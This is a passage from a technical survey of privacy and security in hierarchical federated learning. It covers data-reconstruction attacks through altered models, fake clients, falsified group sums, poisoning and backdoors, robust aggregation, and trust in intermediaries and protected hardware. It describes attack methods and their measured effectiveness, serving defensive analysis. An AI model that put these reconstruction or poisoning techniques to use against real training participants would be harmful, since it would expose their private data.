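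*ARES* (Gong, Zhang et al., 2026) combines inconsistent models with a stronger method of reconstructing images. The server changes the model's parameters but not its architecture. With ten clients per round and secure aggregation in place, the reconstructions averaged 53.7 decibels when the clients held 320 images in total and 51.9 when they held 640. Lam and colleagues got 36.5 decibels from the gradient of a single image. The *ARES* averages can mislead, though, because some of its reconstructions exceed 100 decibels. If half the images scored 100 and the other half scored 7, which is a failed reconstruction, the average would still be about 53.

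Noise weakened the attack. In a test on batches of 32 ImageNet photographs with $\varepsilon = 10$, reconstruction quality fell to about 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 10% of the brightness range. Stronger noise greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

### Can intermediaries catch an altered model?

Attacks of this kind usually assume that nobody checks the model. In *No More Guessing* (2026), for example, clients apply the server's parameters without verifying them. An intermediary that passes the model down to its clients could check it for all of them.

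The simplest protection is for the intermediary to send all 50 clients the same copy of the model. If the group's masks cancel within the group, this stops the server from silencing 49 members. If they cancel only at the central server, the server could still send a working model to one group and an inactive one to the other 19, making the total equal to that group's sum. The intermediaries can prevent this by comparing hashes of their models, which are short fingerprints that differ if the models differ.

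Clients may not trust their own intermediary to do this. Sultan and colleagues therefore let every client hear from several intermediaries.

1. The central server sends each client the model. It also picks a random key, uses it to compute an authentication tag for the model, and hides the key by adding the model's hash to it.
2. It sends the tag and the hidden key to all the intermediaries, and they forward both to every client.
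3. Each client subtracts the hash of its own model to get the key, recomputes the tag, and compares the tags that the different intermediaries sent.
4. A client that finds a mismatch leaves the training.

An honest intermediary forwards the same tag to every client, so the tag cannot match the models of two clients whose models differ. One honest intermediary and two honest clients are therefore enough to detect that the models differ. In the running example each client has only one intermediary, so the guarantee would cover only the groups whose intermediary is honest.

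Clients can also build the comparison into the masks. If each pair derives its mask partly from the model's hash, the masks of clients with different models don't cancel and the sum is useless. *Armadillo* (2025), a secure aggregation protocol without pairwise masks, has clients send their hashes to a set of helpers, who take a majority vote and leave out everyone whose hash differs from the majority's. This protects the target even when the server sends the inactive model to everyone else, because the target's hash is then in the minority and the sum omits its update.

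These comparisons detect nothing if the server sends every client the same altered model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 98% of a batch of 300 examples by altering the model's parameters, without using any data to choose the changes. They attacked one client's update, but if every client takes a single step, the weighted sum of the clients' updates has the same form as one update on all their data. By that reasoning, 50 clients with six images each would be as exposed as one client with 300, although the server would not know which client each image came from. The attack's limits still apply, including the requirement that the model's first layer be fully connected.

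Clients can detect an altered shared model only by inspecting it. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviews the known attacks and argues that none is both highly effective and hard to detect in realistic systems. Some attacks add a layer to the model, which standard model-loading functions either reject or ignore. Others set filters to copy the input unchanged, and a client can spot these by comparing the largest number in a filter with the rest. An existing check on whether one example dominates the gradient works less well. On one conspicuous attack, its score averaged 0.0183 before the alteration and 0.0181 afterwards, against an alarm threshold of 1.

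The hardest attack to spot is SEER, which trains the altered parameters instead of setting them by hand and can extract an image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li found that it depends on clients taking a single training step and on batch normalisation, which federated systems often avoid. They also propose a detector that uses only statistics of the parameters before training, so an intermediary without data could run it once for its whole group.

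Their conclusion that these attacks pose no serious practical threat came before the attack by Gong and colleagues, which needs no extra layer and also worked when clients trained for several passes on batches of eight. However, Gong and colleagues set most of the filters in each client's model to zero to separate the clients under secure aggregation. A simple inspection should reveal this, so the practical risk depends largely on whether anyone inspects the models.

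A protocol can also withhold sums that too few clients contributed to. In *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the server learns the sum at a position only if at least $t$ honest clients sent a non-zero value there. With $t = 2$, the sum of 0, 0 and 4 would stay hidden. The guarantee holds even if the server alters the model and colludes with a limited share of the clients. However, the server learns which positions are non-zero in each client's update, which in some keyboard models reveals the words typed.

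### Groups filled with fake clients

An intermediary that can register fake clients can isolate one client in a group of 50 by creating the 49 colluders itself. Masks within the group don't protect the target, because the fake clients know the masks they share with it. Requiring a minimum of 34 participants doesn't help either, because fake clients count toward the minimum.

Sultan and colleagues therefore assume that at least two clients stay honest, and point out that otherwise the other clients could expose a target's update. They also give every client a certified key, which stops strangers from impersonating clients only if the attacker can't obtain certificates for clients that don't exist.

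Fake clients also weaken shared noise. When the 50 members of a group each add a share of the noise, the fake ones can leave theirs out or subtract it. If the other 49 members are all fake, the target's update has only its own noise, 14% of the intended amount.

Schemes in which masks cancel only at the central server protect better against a single malicious intermediary. An intermediary with 49 fake clients still sees the target's update under a mask, as long as the scheme tolerates 49 colluders, and the final total also includes the 950 clients in the other groups. But a central server that admits all the clients can create 999 fake ones alongside the target.

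### Invented group sums

An intermediary can also leave its clients' updates alone and report a number of its own choosing. In the six-client example, intermediary A had 400 of the 600 examples and an honest average of 2. If it reported −10 instead, the server would compute

$$\frac{400 \times (-10) + 200 \times 5}{600} = -5$$

instead of 3. It could also report the true average and exaggerate its example count. If it claimed 4,000 examples, the result would be 2.14, closer to its own group's average.

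With 20 equal groups, each report has a weight of 0.05, so an intermediary must change its report by 20 to move the global average by 1. If the server clips the reports to a length of $C$, a dishonest intermediary can shift the average by at most $0.1C$. If each of 1,000 individual updates is instead limited to a length of $C$, one dishonest client can shift the average by at most $0.002C$, so a dishonest intermediary has as much influence as 50 dishonest clients.

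Clipping a report requires reading it. When the masks cancel only at the server, each report looks random, so the server can't tell a false one from a true one.

Storing the same data on more than one server makes falsification detectable. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers hold secret shares of the sum, with two servers holding each share. Every server computes the new model and sends the others its hash, and they stop if the hashes differ. One server cannot falsify the result unnoticed, because another holds a copy of each share it might change. When each client reports to a single intermediary, nobody else has a copy to check against.

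### Poisoned updates and the need to see them

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning, in which an attacker changes a client's training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker writes the update directly. The attacker may aim to ruin the model or to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs containing a trigger.

Plain averaging offers no resistance. If five clients send 3, 4, 5, 4 and 100 for some parameter, the average is 23.2. Robust rules limit the effect of the outlier:

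- The median is 4.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 4.3.
- Krum picks the one update closest to its nearest neighbours, here 4.

These rules lose accuracy when honest clients have very different data, and attackers can craft updates that stay just inside the normal range. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) addresses both problems by weighting each update according to its distance from the median. With up to 40% malicious clients, it was up to 42 percentage points more accurate than other robust rules, and it matched plain averaging under subtle attacks. But like the three rules above, it needs every client's update.

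A server that sees only group sums can take a median of the groups, but an attacker then needs far fewer clients to control the result. The table shows how many clients the attacker needs to move one parameter arbitrarily far when 1,000 clients are split into 20 groups and the attacker can choose which groups its clients join. With an even number of values, the median is the mean of the middle two, so an attacker who controls half the values can control the median.

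| Rule | Malicious clients needed | Who sees individual updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | 1 | Nobody |
| Average in each group, median of the groups | 10, one in each of ten groups | Nobody |
| Median in each group, median of the groups | 250, in ten groups of 25 | The intermediaries |
| Median over all clients | 500 | The central server |

The two rules that hide every update, if clients mask their updates within each group, also fail with the fewest attackers. Dropping suspicious groups, as Wainakh and colleagues suggest, discards many honest updates when attackers are spread out. If 1% of clients are malicious and join groups at random, about 40% of groups of 50 contain at least one. Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHIELD* that robust rules designed for a flat system are ineffective in a hierarchical one. They propose a rule designed for several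 layers and report that it stopped poisoning with negligible effect on normal performance.

Limiting the length of each update helps, and it doesn't reveal the update if the protocol can enforce the limit on hidden values. *Armadillo*, which validates clients' inputs, describes such limits as a practical first defence that more sophisticated attacks can evade. It cites a test in which a limit set at the 90th percentile of honest updates' lengths almost stopped backdoor attacks that rely on inflated updates.

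Some designs let two servers filter client updates that neither can read, but the data used for filtering can leak information. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025), in *DSFL*, found such a leak in an earlier scheme, LSFL. In LSFL, each client adds noise to its update for server 1 and subtracts the same noise for server 2, so the two shares average to the update. Server 2 then halves each share it holds, subtracts the global average, and sends the results to server 1 to help it find outliers.

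Suppose three clients hold updates of 5, 9 and 4, with noise of 10, −3 and 7. Server 1 receives 15, 6 and 11, server 2 receives −5, 12 and −3, and the average update is 6. Server 2 sends the differences −8.5, 0 and −7.5. If client 1 tells server 1 that its other share was −5, server 1 can compute the global average as −2.5 + 8.5 = 6. Client 2's other share is then 2 × (0 + 6) = 12, so its update is (6 + 12)/2 = 9. Server 1 can find client 3's update in the same way. One colluding client is therefore enough to expose every client's update, and server 1 doesn't need even that if it sees the new global model, because it can work out the average from the model.

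Herath and colleagues' scheme scores and filters clients by group, and uses secret sharing to reduce the risk from collusion. In tests with up to 30% malicious clients, it reached 97.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while plain averaging fell to 9.39% under a moderate attack, no better than guessing among ten classes. The scheme still assumes that both servers follow the protocol.

### Does an extra layer dilute the damage?

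*Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* compares poisoning in systems with different numbers of layers. The tests used 100 clients and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). The three-layer system had 20 edge servers with five clients each, and the four-layer system added four servers above these. All servers used plain averaging, and up to ten clients or ten edge servers were malicious.

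- **Random labels:** ten malicious clients raised the error rate on MNIST by only 0.2%.
- **Clients that flip the signs of their parameters:** ten of them clearly damaged the flat system but had little effect on the layered ones.
- **Edge servers that flip signs:** in the three-layer system, even ten of them raised the error by at most 0.4% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the increase was 3% to 4%. The four-layer system did slightly better.
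- **Backdoors:** the attack succeeded most often with four layers, then with three, and least often in the flat system. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

The paper credits the extra averaging for the resistance to untargeted attacks. But averaging in two steps gives each client the same weight as averaging in one, so the extra averaging can't dilute a poisoned update any further.

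A more likely explanation for the backdoor's higher success rate is that the layered systems trained more, which may have given it more chances to take hold. Over 20 global rounds, the lowest edge servers averaged their clients' models 40 times with three layers and 120 times with four. The layered models were also more accurate when there was no attack.

The result for edge servers is hard to reconcile with the described attack. If half of 20 equally weighted servers reversed the signs of all their parameters, the average would be close to zero and the model would be useless. The simulated attack was probably milder.

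Overlapping coverage made backdoors worse, because a malicious client within range of two edge servers can be counted in both group averages. Neural Cleanse, a method that repairs neurons a backdoor may have affected, greatly reduced the backdoors' success in every system. Neural Cleanse doesn't need individual updates, since the central server can apply it to the finished global model.

### Filters can help a curious client

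Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, study a client that poisons the model to learn about other clients' data. A poorly trained model leaks more through its updates, so an attacker benefits from slowing training. Like the attacker in Wilson and colleagues' tests, the client reconstructs images from two consecutive global models. Secure aggregation doesn't stop this, because every client receives the global model.

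The tests used ten clients, one of them malicious, and images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In one attack, the malicious client reversed the signs of its update, which cut the final accuracy on MNIST from 81.4% to 48.1% and made the reconstructions more accurate. The next table gives the accuracy on MNIST from a separate set of runs in which the server used a robust rule. The DnC filter looks for outliers along the main directions in which the updates vary, and the FreqFed filter looks for them in the updates' frequency patterns.

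| Server's rule | Attacker only listens | Attacker reverses signs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 49.5% |
| DnC | 69.8% | 58.0% |
| FreqFed | 74.7% | 67.2% |
| Median | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| Krum | 59.2% | 53.2% |

Every robust rule restored some accuracy under attack, but when the attacker only listened, the robust rules reduced accuracy and made reconstruction easier than plain averaging did. Under attack, some rules made reconstruction harder, such as the median against reversed signs on Fashion-MNIST, while DnC could make it easier even though it improved accuracy. Yue and colleagues reported that a poorly chosen defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10% to 15%. Noise that the clients added themselves also helped the attacker in the first 20 rounds, apparently because it slowed training.

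Part of the reason is that filters leave fewer clients in the average. Krum, the extreme case, keeps one update and discards the rest. If an intermediary used Krum on its group of 50, it would send the central server a single client's update, with no others averaged in to hide it. Averaging several selected updates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The experiments cover small images and ten clients, so they are better evidence for a small consortium than for a large group.

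### TierSecAgg: hidden votes and error correction

In *TIERSECAGG*, Joo, Hong and Shin (2026) try to combine privacy with resistance to dishonest parties by having each client send only the sign of its gradient, +1 or −1, for each parameter. The intermediary takes a majority vote of its group, and the central server takes a weighted majority of the groups. A malicious client has only one vote per parameter, however extreme its data, so it gains nothing by inflating its update.

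Ordinary secure aggregation would reveal the tally to the intermediary, for example 31 votes to 19. TierSecAgg reveals only the winner, by turning the majority rule into a polynomial. With three clients each voting +1 or −1, the tally $x$ is −3, −1, 1 or 3. Modulo 5, the polynomial $F(x) = 2x^3 - x$ gives 1 for the positive tallies and 4, which stands for −1, for the negative ones. If the votes are +1, +1 and −1, for example, then $x = 1$ and $F(x) = 1$.

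1. Before the round, the clients jointly create a random number $a$ that none of them knows. They hold secret shares of $a$, $a^2$ and $a^3$.
2. Each client splits its vote into shares for the group. By adding up the shares it holds, each gets a share of $x$.
3. The clients send the intermediary their shares of $x - a$. It reconstructs this number, $y$, and sends it to the group. If $a$ is 3, then $y$ is −2, or 3 modulo 5. Because $a$ is random, $y$ reveals nothing about $x$.
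4. Since $x = y + a$, the polynomial expands modulo 5 to

$$F(x) = 2y^3 + y^2a + ya^2 + 2a^3 - y - a .$$

Each client knows $y$ and has shares of the powers of $a$, so it can compute a share of the result on its own. The intermediary combines these shares and gets 1, which means a majority for +1.

The shares lie on a curve, and with more shares than necessary the intermediary can correct wrong ones. With $n$ clients and a collusion threshold of $t$, it can tolerate $e$ corrupted shares and $s$ dropouts if

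$$2e + s \le n - 2t - 1 .$$

A group of 50 with $t = 10$ could handle ten corrupted shares and nine dropouts at once. With the largest allowed threshold, 24, it could handle only one dropout. In tests with five groups of six clients and $t = 1$, accuracy on motion-sensor data stayed at 92.33% up to the limit of 3, then fell to 90.84%, 72.14% and 40.13% at 4, 5 and 6. The method repairs corrupted shares but cannot detect a client that deliberately votes the wrong way.

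### False reports that TierSecAgg can only bound

The intermediaries' results also need protection from the central server and from intermediaries that cheat. Each intermediary multiplies its group's result by the group's weight and adds a mask, chosen so that all the intermediaries' masks cancel when added together. It splits the masked number into shares for the other intermediaries, which check that the shares are consistent and forward them to the server. The server corrects errors, recovers the masked numbers and adds them up, so it learns the weighted total but not each group's result.

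Joo and colleagues distinguish four ways for an intermediary to cheat:

- It can hand out inconsistent shares. The check catches this, except with negligible probability.
- It can try to tell the server and the other intermediaries different things. The protocol prevents this, because the server receives the number only through the shares.
- It can later deny what it reported. The other intermediaries' shares are enough to reconstruct it.
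- It can invent its group's result and share the false number correctly. Nothing detects this.

For the last case, they prove that if $t$ intermediaries lie and no group has a weight above $D_{\max}$, the total changes by at most $2tD_{\max}$. The error correction requires that fewer than a quarter of the intermediaries are dishonest, so at most four of 20. With groups of weight 50, four liars can change the total by 400, on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. If the vote would be 13 to 7 for an increase with every intermediary honest, four liars from the winning side make it 9 to 11 and reverse the result. They could not reverse a vote of 15 to 5.

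Joo and colleagues simulated attacks with ten intermediaries, each serving three clients, and a limit of two dishonest intermediaries. Accuracy on the motion-sensor data was 91.63% without an attack.

| Dishonest intermediaries | Invented result (sign reversed) | Inconsistent shares, with protection | Inconsistent shares, without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.58% | 91.63% | 93.58% |
| 2 | 92.25% | 91.63% | 92.25% |
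| 3 | 90.06% | 18.90% | 90.06% |

Invented results did little damage, but inconsistent shares also did little damage without protection, so these figures don't show that training needed the protection. With three dishonest intermediaries, the protected system aborted every round and learned almost nothing. The simulation assumed that the server can correct for up to two dishonest intermediaries, but in the basic protocol even one that hands out inconsistent shares can force an abort. Joo and colleagues describe a fallback that identifies and excludes that intermediary, which requires a check for each intermediary, but the experiments did not use it.

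### TierSecAgg's assumptions and costs

The guarantees require the central server to follow the protocol and not collude with the intermediaries. An intermediary may lie to the central server, but it must follow the protocol towards its own clients, so attacks in which it manipulates messages to extract their votes are outside the model. The protocol therefore doesn't protect against fake clients. If 49 fake members of a group of 50 split their votes almost evenly, the one real client casts the deciding vote on every parameter, and the group's result is that client's own list of signs.

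Voting by sign can also reduce accuracy, regardless of the cryptography. With six groups of five clients, it was more accurate than federated averaging on MNIST (96.84% against 95.54%) and Fashion-MNIST (82.70% against 79.93%), but less accurate on the motion-sensor data (89.22% against 93.59%).

Preparing the random numbers takes far more communication than the vote. For the motion-sensor model, with about 37,000 parameters, the preparation takes about 95 megabytes per round and the vote takes 4.19 megabytes. For the image model, with about 455,000 parameters, the preparation takes about 1.15 gigabytes. Deriving some of the numbers from shared seeds more than halves this, but makes the privacy depend on cryptographic assumptions. The computation is light. After the preparation, each client needs about 0.12 seconds per round for the image model, and the central server needs 0.28 seconds,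 or 2.4 seconds when it has to correct errors.

Clients in larger groups send more data, because each client sends a share of its vote to every other member and the polynomial's degree grows with the group. By the paper's formulas, each client in a group of 50 would send about 38 megabytes per round for the vote on a million-parameter model, and at least another 77 megabytes for the preparation. An unprotected update with 16 bits per parameter is two megabytes.

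## Choosing, trusting and coordinating the intermediaries

Most layered designs protect clients only if the intermediary and the central server do not pool their information. Joo and colleagues defend this assumption for TierSecAgg by pointing to separately administered organisations, such as a company that runs edge servers under a service agreement and a cloud provider that trains the model.

Replacing one server with 20 intermediaries does not by itself make clients safer. Suppose clients send plain updates and each operator has a 1% chance of abusing them. With a single server, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 clients are exposed, an average of 10 clients. With 20 independent intermediaries serving 50 clients each, the average is still 20 × 0.01 × 50 = 10, but the chance that at least one group is exposed rises to 18%. Clients are safer only if their intermediary is less likely to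 misbehave than the server, or if an attacker needs both the intermediary and the server. If the two each have an independent 1% chance of misbehaving, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. But they are likely to fail together if they share an owner, software supplier or source of funding.

The useful questions about an intermediary are who writes its software, who could compel or pay its operator to collude, and what evidence of separation a client can get.

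### Network equipment

Routers and mobile base stations already sit between the clients and the server. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that different manufacturers usually make the equipment at different levels of a network, which puts clients, intermediaries and server in different "trust regions". They also raise the main objection, that the protocol's software often belongs to the party that trains the model. If a model owner installs a sealed aggregation program on a phone company's base stations, the model owner still controls what happens to the updates. They suggest giving the protocol to another party and verifying its execution cryptographically, but do not work out how.

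The model owner may be a large customer of the network operator, and many governments require telecom companies to assist with interception. A client can find out whose network it is using, but it can't see which program a base station runs.

A system may also choose its aggregators for speed. *EdgeFaaS* (Vadnere, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs programs across devices, edge servers and the cloud. Its users can name the servers they trust to store their data, but the system places each group's aggregation on the edge server with the shortest average network delay, and that server may belong to anyone.

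A home router is easier to trust, at least when the household controls it, but it aggregates updates from few clients. For a family of four, the leading term of Elkordy and colleagues' leakage bound is $0.14\,d^*$, about 14 times its value for a group of 50.

### An institution the client already deals with

The case for using an institution as an aggregator is strongest when it already holds the data. A hospital that combines updates from its own departments learns little that it could not read in its records. The case is weaker if one hospital combines updates for a whole region, because the other hospitals' patients never gave it their data.

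Clients do not always trust the institutions they know. Lei, Abid and colleagues (2026), in *Private Computation Space*, cite a survey of US farmers in which 69% had privacy concerns about sharing data, 73% did not trust private companies and 58% did not trust the government. Many of these farmers might not trust an aggregator run by a seed company or a public agency any more than a distant server.

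The best-documented deployment with separate operators collects browser statistics from Firefox, not model updates. *Built for Privacy* (Mozilla, 2023) explains that Mozilla needed independent organisations because its privacy methods divide the work between two parties. It engaged the cloud company Fastly to run a relay that hides where encrypted data came from, and Divvi Up for statistics. Divvi Up is a service of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which also runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt.

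Divvi Up's part of the system splits each measurement into secret shares for two servers, much as Wei and colleagues' scheme splits gradients. Neither server sees a measurement as long as at least one follows the protocol, according to *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026).

The outside operator also wrote its own software. Divvi Up reports that its engineers built an aggregator called Janus while developing the protocol with Firefox engineers and other organisations through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. An operator that implements a public specification has more control than one that runs a partner's closed-source program. ISRG also reports a successful test on live data with Mozilla and Cloudflare.

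Users still depend on Mozilla's choice of partners, and they can check mainly the partners' identity and reputation. Arranging the separation also takes time. The collaboration on the protocol ran through 2022 and 2023. The working group had planned to submit the specification for publication in December 2023, but in October 2026 it was still a draft, in its twentieth numbered version.

This arrangement needs only two independent operators for any number of clients. A hierarchy with 20 intermediaries needs 20 operators that are independent of the server, or at least one for each group that wants to hide its updates from the server. Recruiting these operators may be harder than running the cryptography.

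### A client elected by its peers

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also consider making one of the clients the intermediary, which they call a super-node.

1. Clients form groups by location, computing power or their position in a peer-to-peer network.
2. The clients that are online in a group learn about one another, as secure aggregation also requires.
3. They hold a random election in which each of them is equally likely to win.
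4. The winner collects the group's updates, preferably through secure aggregation, and adds noise before reporting.
5. It serves for as long as it stays online. The group then elects a replacement.

They leave the voting protocol to existing research on peer-to-peer networks. A simple lottery shows what the protocol has to achieve. Each of 50 clients picks a number from 0 to 49 and publishes a hash of the number with some random padding, so that it can't change the number later. Then all the clients reveal their numbers, and the sum modulo 50 identifies the winner. The result is random if at least one client picks its number honestly at random. But the last client to reveal can work out the result first and refuse to continue if it dislikes the winner. To prevent this, clients can give one another secret shares of their numbers in advance and rebuild any number that its owner withholds. This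 requires enough honest clients to rebuild a number without help, and too few dishonest clients to rebuild one early.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore limit the number of dishonest clients. If $k_i$ clients are online in group $i$ and $\zeta_i$ of them are dishonest, they require

$$\zeta_i < \frac{k_i-1}{2} \quad\text{or}\quad \zeta_i \le \frac{k_i-1}{3}.$$

The looser limit covers conventional faults, and the stricter one covers Byzantine faults, in which clients may behave arbitrarily, such as by telling different peers different things. A group with all 50 members online can tolerate 24 dishonest clients under the looser limit and 16 under the stricter one. With only ten online, it can tolerate four and three. A group that is safe at night, when most phones are charging, might therefore be unsafe at noon, when fewer are online.

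If five of the 50 clients are curious, even a fair election will choose a curious one 10% of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues advise against a new election every round, because each winner sees sensitive information about the group. Over 200 rounds of random draws, about 49 of the 50 members would hold the role at least once.

The five curious clients hold the role for 20 of the 200 rounds on average, whether one client serves throughout or the role rotates. If one client serves throughout, there is a 10% chance that it is curious and sees everything. If the role rotates, curious clients will almost certainly see something, but each will see only about four rounds.

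Whether rotating the intermediary role among clients is riskier than leaving it with one client depends on what the intermediary receives. If it receives plain updates, one round may be enough to reconstruct data, so rotation would eventually expose nearly everybody. If it receives group sums, rotation leaves curious clients with fewer sums to work from, an advantage that Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not discuss. Lam and colleagues' method would need about 100 rounds of sums to separate the updates of a group of 50, if their results carry over to a group that small. One long-serving client would have 200 rounds, while the five curious clients would have about 20 between them.

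A client elected as the local aggregator also knows what an ordinary member knows. It can subtract its own update from the sum, and it holds shares of the other members' mask secrets, so a group should count it as one colluder from the start.

Electing the intermediary at random makes it harder to bribe, because nobody knows in advance who it will be. But the model owner normally writes the app that every client runs, including the election code, so it could rig the election. It could also add fake clients, and adding 50 to a group of 50 would win it half the elections on average. Members can check that the lottery followed its rules, but they can't check who controls the winning account.

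A system can pick a committee instead of a single intermediary, as *DisAgg* does. With more than 10,000 clients on 5G connections, DisAgg's total running time was at most a third of OPA's, the fastest earlier protocol in the comparison.

### Protected hardware

With a trusted execution environment, clients trust a processor and a published program instead of the operator. Lei and colleagues, led from Cornell University, built such a system for farms, with a single protected aggregator in a public cloud between the farms and the model developers. Before sending anything, a client does the following:

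1. It asks the aggregator for an attestation quote, a statement signed by the processor with measurements of the virtual machine, operating system kernel, boot settings and program.
2. It compares the quote with a reference hash of the open-source program.
3. It decides whether to accept the training request. Its own rules may forbid some requests, for example because their privacy settings are too weak.
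4. It trains locally and uploads the result over an encrypted connection.

This is better evidence of separation than a contract or a reputation, because the client's software can check it every time. But someone still has to read the program to confirm that it does what it should. The check also makes upgrades awkward, because each new version has a new hash that every client has to learn at the same moment. Lei and colleagues suggest recording versions in a public log. Google's system already uses such logs, and Daly and colleagues point out that auditors can inspect them without owning a participating phone.

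The operator usually still writes the software. Bribing the operator, who can't read the protected memory, achieves less than it would with ordinary servers. An attacker would do better to target the chip maker, which certifies the processor with its keys, or to look for flaws in the chip. Lei and colleagues exclude hardware attacks and side channels (such as inferring secrets from timing) from their threat model.

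An operator can also misuse hardware that works correctly. *DIST-FL* (2026) identifies two ways. The operator controls what enters and leaves the protected area, so it can influence which clients take part. It can also roll the program back to an earlier saved state and repeat an aggregation without one client's message. The difference between the two results is then that client's update.

Daly and colleagues block such reruns with a separate service that records each program's progress. Suppose a training program releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, it can restart only from a state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. This prevents anyone from obtaining a second release of round 190 with fresh noise and averaging the two releases to cancel part of the noise.

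Noise added inside the hardware also limits what an operator gains by choosing the participants. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) notes that fake clients can't undermine this noise, and that clients do less work than under cryptographic secure aggregation.

Lei and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 2% of total training time. They ran the system for six months at three plant-research sites in New York and for ten months with data from ten Californian weather stations. The deployments show that the system works on poor rural connections. They don't test whether distrustful farmers would join, because the weather data were public and the New York sites were research facilities. A hierarchy that relied on protected hardware at every level would also need it at each of its 20 intermediaries.

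### Forming groups and moving between them

Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend small groups but leave how to keep them small to future research. Natural groupings rarely have a convenient size. In the consortium organised by country, for example, merging the smallest regions would hide their members better, but a hospital might then have to accept an intermediary in another country.

Wainakh et al. propose grouping users who trust each other, arguing that attackers would find it harder to join such groups. Members could then add less noise to their own updates. But friends and colleagues know a lot about one another, which helps a curious member interpret the sum of the others' updates.

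A phone that moves out of its base station's area mid-round counts as a dropout in the old group and can't join the new group's masks until the next setup. The old and new groups' sums may also reveal its update by subtraction, as earlier sections explained. Both problems are smaller when pairwise masks span all the groups and cancel only at the central server. A phone can then send its masked update to the nearest relay, as long as exactly one relay counts it.

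Clients that mask within a group must also agree on new secrets whenever its membership changes.

### Delays, slow clients and lost intermediaries

Vadnere and colleagues measured network delays for 100 Raspberry Pi computers at five sites, each with its own edge server. A round trip took 0.02 to 0.09 seconds between device and edge server, 0.14 to 0.18 seconds between edge server and cloud, and 0.16 to 0.21 seconds directly between device and cloud. At every site, the two hops through the edge server took at least as long as the direct route. A hierarchy that reports to the cloud after every group average therefore saves time by sending less data over the long link to the cloud and by letting each group work without waiting for the others, not by reducing network delay.

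Simulations often ignore some of the delay that intermediaries add. *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Social Network with Mobility (2025)*, for example, treats the delay between edge servers and the central server as negligible compared with computation and the clients' uploads. That is reasonable for a delay of a fifth of a second, but slow participants add far more delay in a system that waits for everyone. If each client is late 1% of the time, a group of 50 has a late member in 39% of rounds, and a system of 1,000 has one in practically every round. Adding a layer does not help if each aggregator waits for all its clients and the central server waits for every group.

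Vadnere and colleagues compared a flat system with hierarchies of 50, 20 and 10 devices per group. Every device trained for 2,500 steps on MNIST digits and sent its model for averaging after every 100 steps. The flat system averaged all the models 25 times. In the hierarchies, the edge servers averaged their own groups 25 times, but the cloud combined the groups only five times. Training time fell with each reduction in group size, but accuracy also fell, from 84.74% in the flat system to 70.96% with ten groups of ten. They attribute the drop in accuracy to each group's model being trained on fewer devices, and so on fewer examples. Groups that report to the cloud after every average would avoid this drop. Even the flat result is low for MNIST, so the gap might be smaller in a better-tuned system.

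Asynchronous training avoids waiting by combining updates as they arrive. Lei and colleagues' server combines updates, with noise, once any $K$ have arrived. They replayed the recorded availability of the ten weather stations, with one round per hour, and aimed for 80 combined updates. In a bad week, when stations were online only 52.3% of the time, $K = 8$ needed 156 rounds, and $K = 10$ did not finish within the week's 168. Training was faster with small $K$, but at $K$ of 3 or less there were too few updates to average out the noise and the model collapsed. $K = 8$ gave nearly the same accuracy as training without noise.

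Ordinary pairwise masks suit this method poorly because clients must agree on partners before anyone knows whose update will arrive first. Lei and colleagues rejected multi-party cryptography for rural networks partly because it needs several rounds of coordination and works poorly when participants drop out. *RaSA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines coded computation with repeated secret shares so that hierarchical aggregation can continue despite slow links and dropouts, and it also detects malicious edge servers. Its decoding was 1.33 and 6.4 times faster than with two earlier kinds of code.

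If an intermediary crashes before reporting, the system loses the group's updates for that round or has to appoint a replacement. When clients use masks, a replacement can create a privacy risk. Suppose the old intermediary had already collected shares of client 3's private mask, and the new one believes that client 3 has dropped out and asks for shares of its pairwise masks. Together the two could unmask client 3's update. Clients must therefore remember which kind of share they have disclosed for each client and refuse to disclose the other kind, even to a new intermediary. A replacement also must not add fresh noise to a sum already reported, because the server could average the two noisy versions to reduce the noise.

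### What data-protection authorities say

Data-protection guidance on federated learning contains little about intermediaries. The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), written with Spain's data-protection agency, describes systems with one central server and systems with none. It warns developers not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous, and advises them to assess case by case, during design, whether anyone could extract information about a person from what the parties exchange. The EDPS expects reconstruction to be impossible in most cases, but it recommends safeguards such as secure aggregation, protected hardware and differential privacy, and points out that attackers can target the weakest link. The document is not a statement of EDPS policy.

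A guest post by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), lists an attacker who can observe a single client's update among the risks that organisations should assess. An intermediary that receives plain updates can do this. The ICO also recommends a "motivated intruder" test, which asks whether a determined person could identify someone, and tells organisations to consider the means available to all parties. For a hierarchy, that implies testing the intermediary and the central server separately and then together.

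The ICO's *Federated learning* guidance adds that federated learning with a central server requires a trusted third party. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of changes in UK data law.

None of these documents settles whether a group sum is personal data. Under a case-by-case test, the answer could differ between a sum over 50 phones and a sum over three hospitals, or between a group in which every member always reports and one in which sometimes only one member does.

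### Five designs compared

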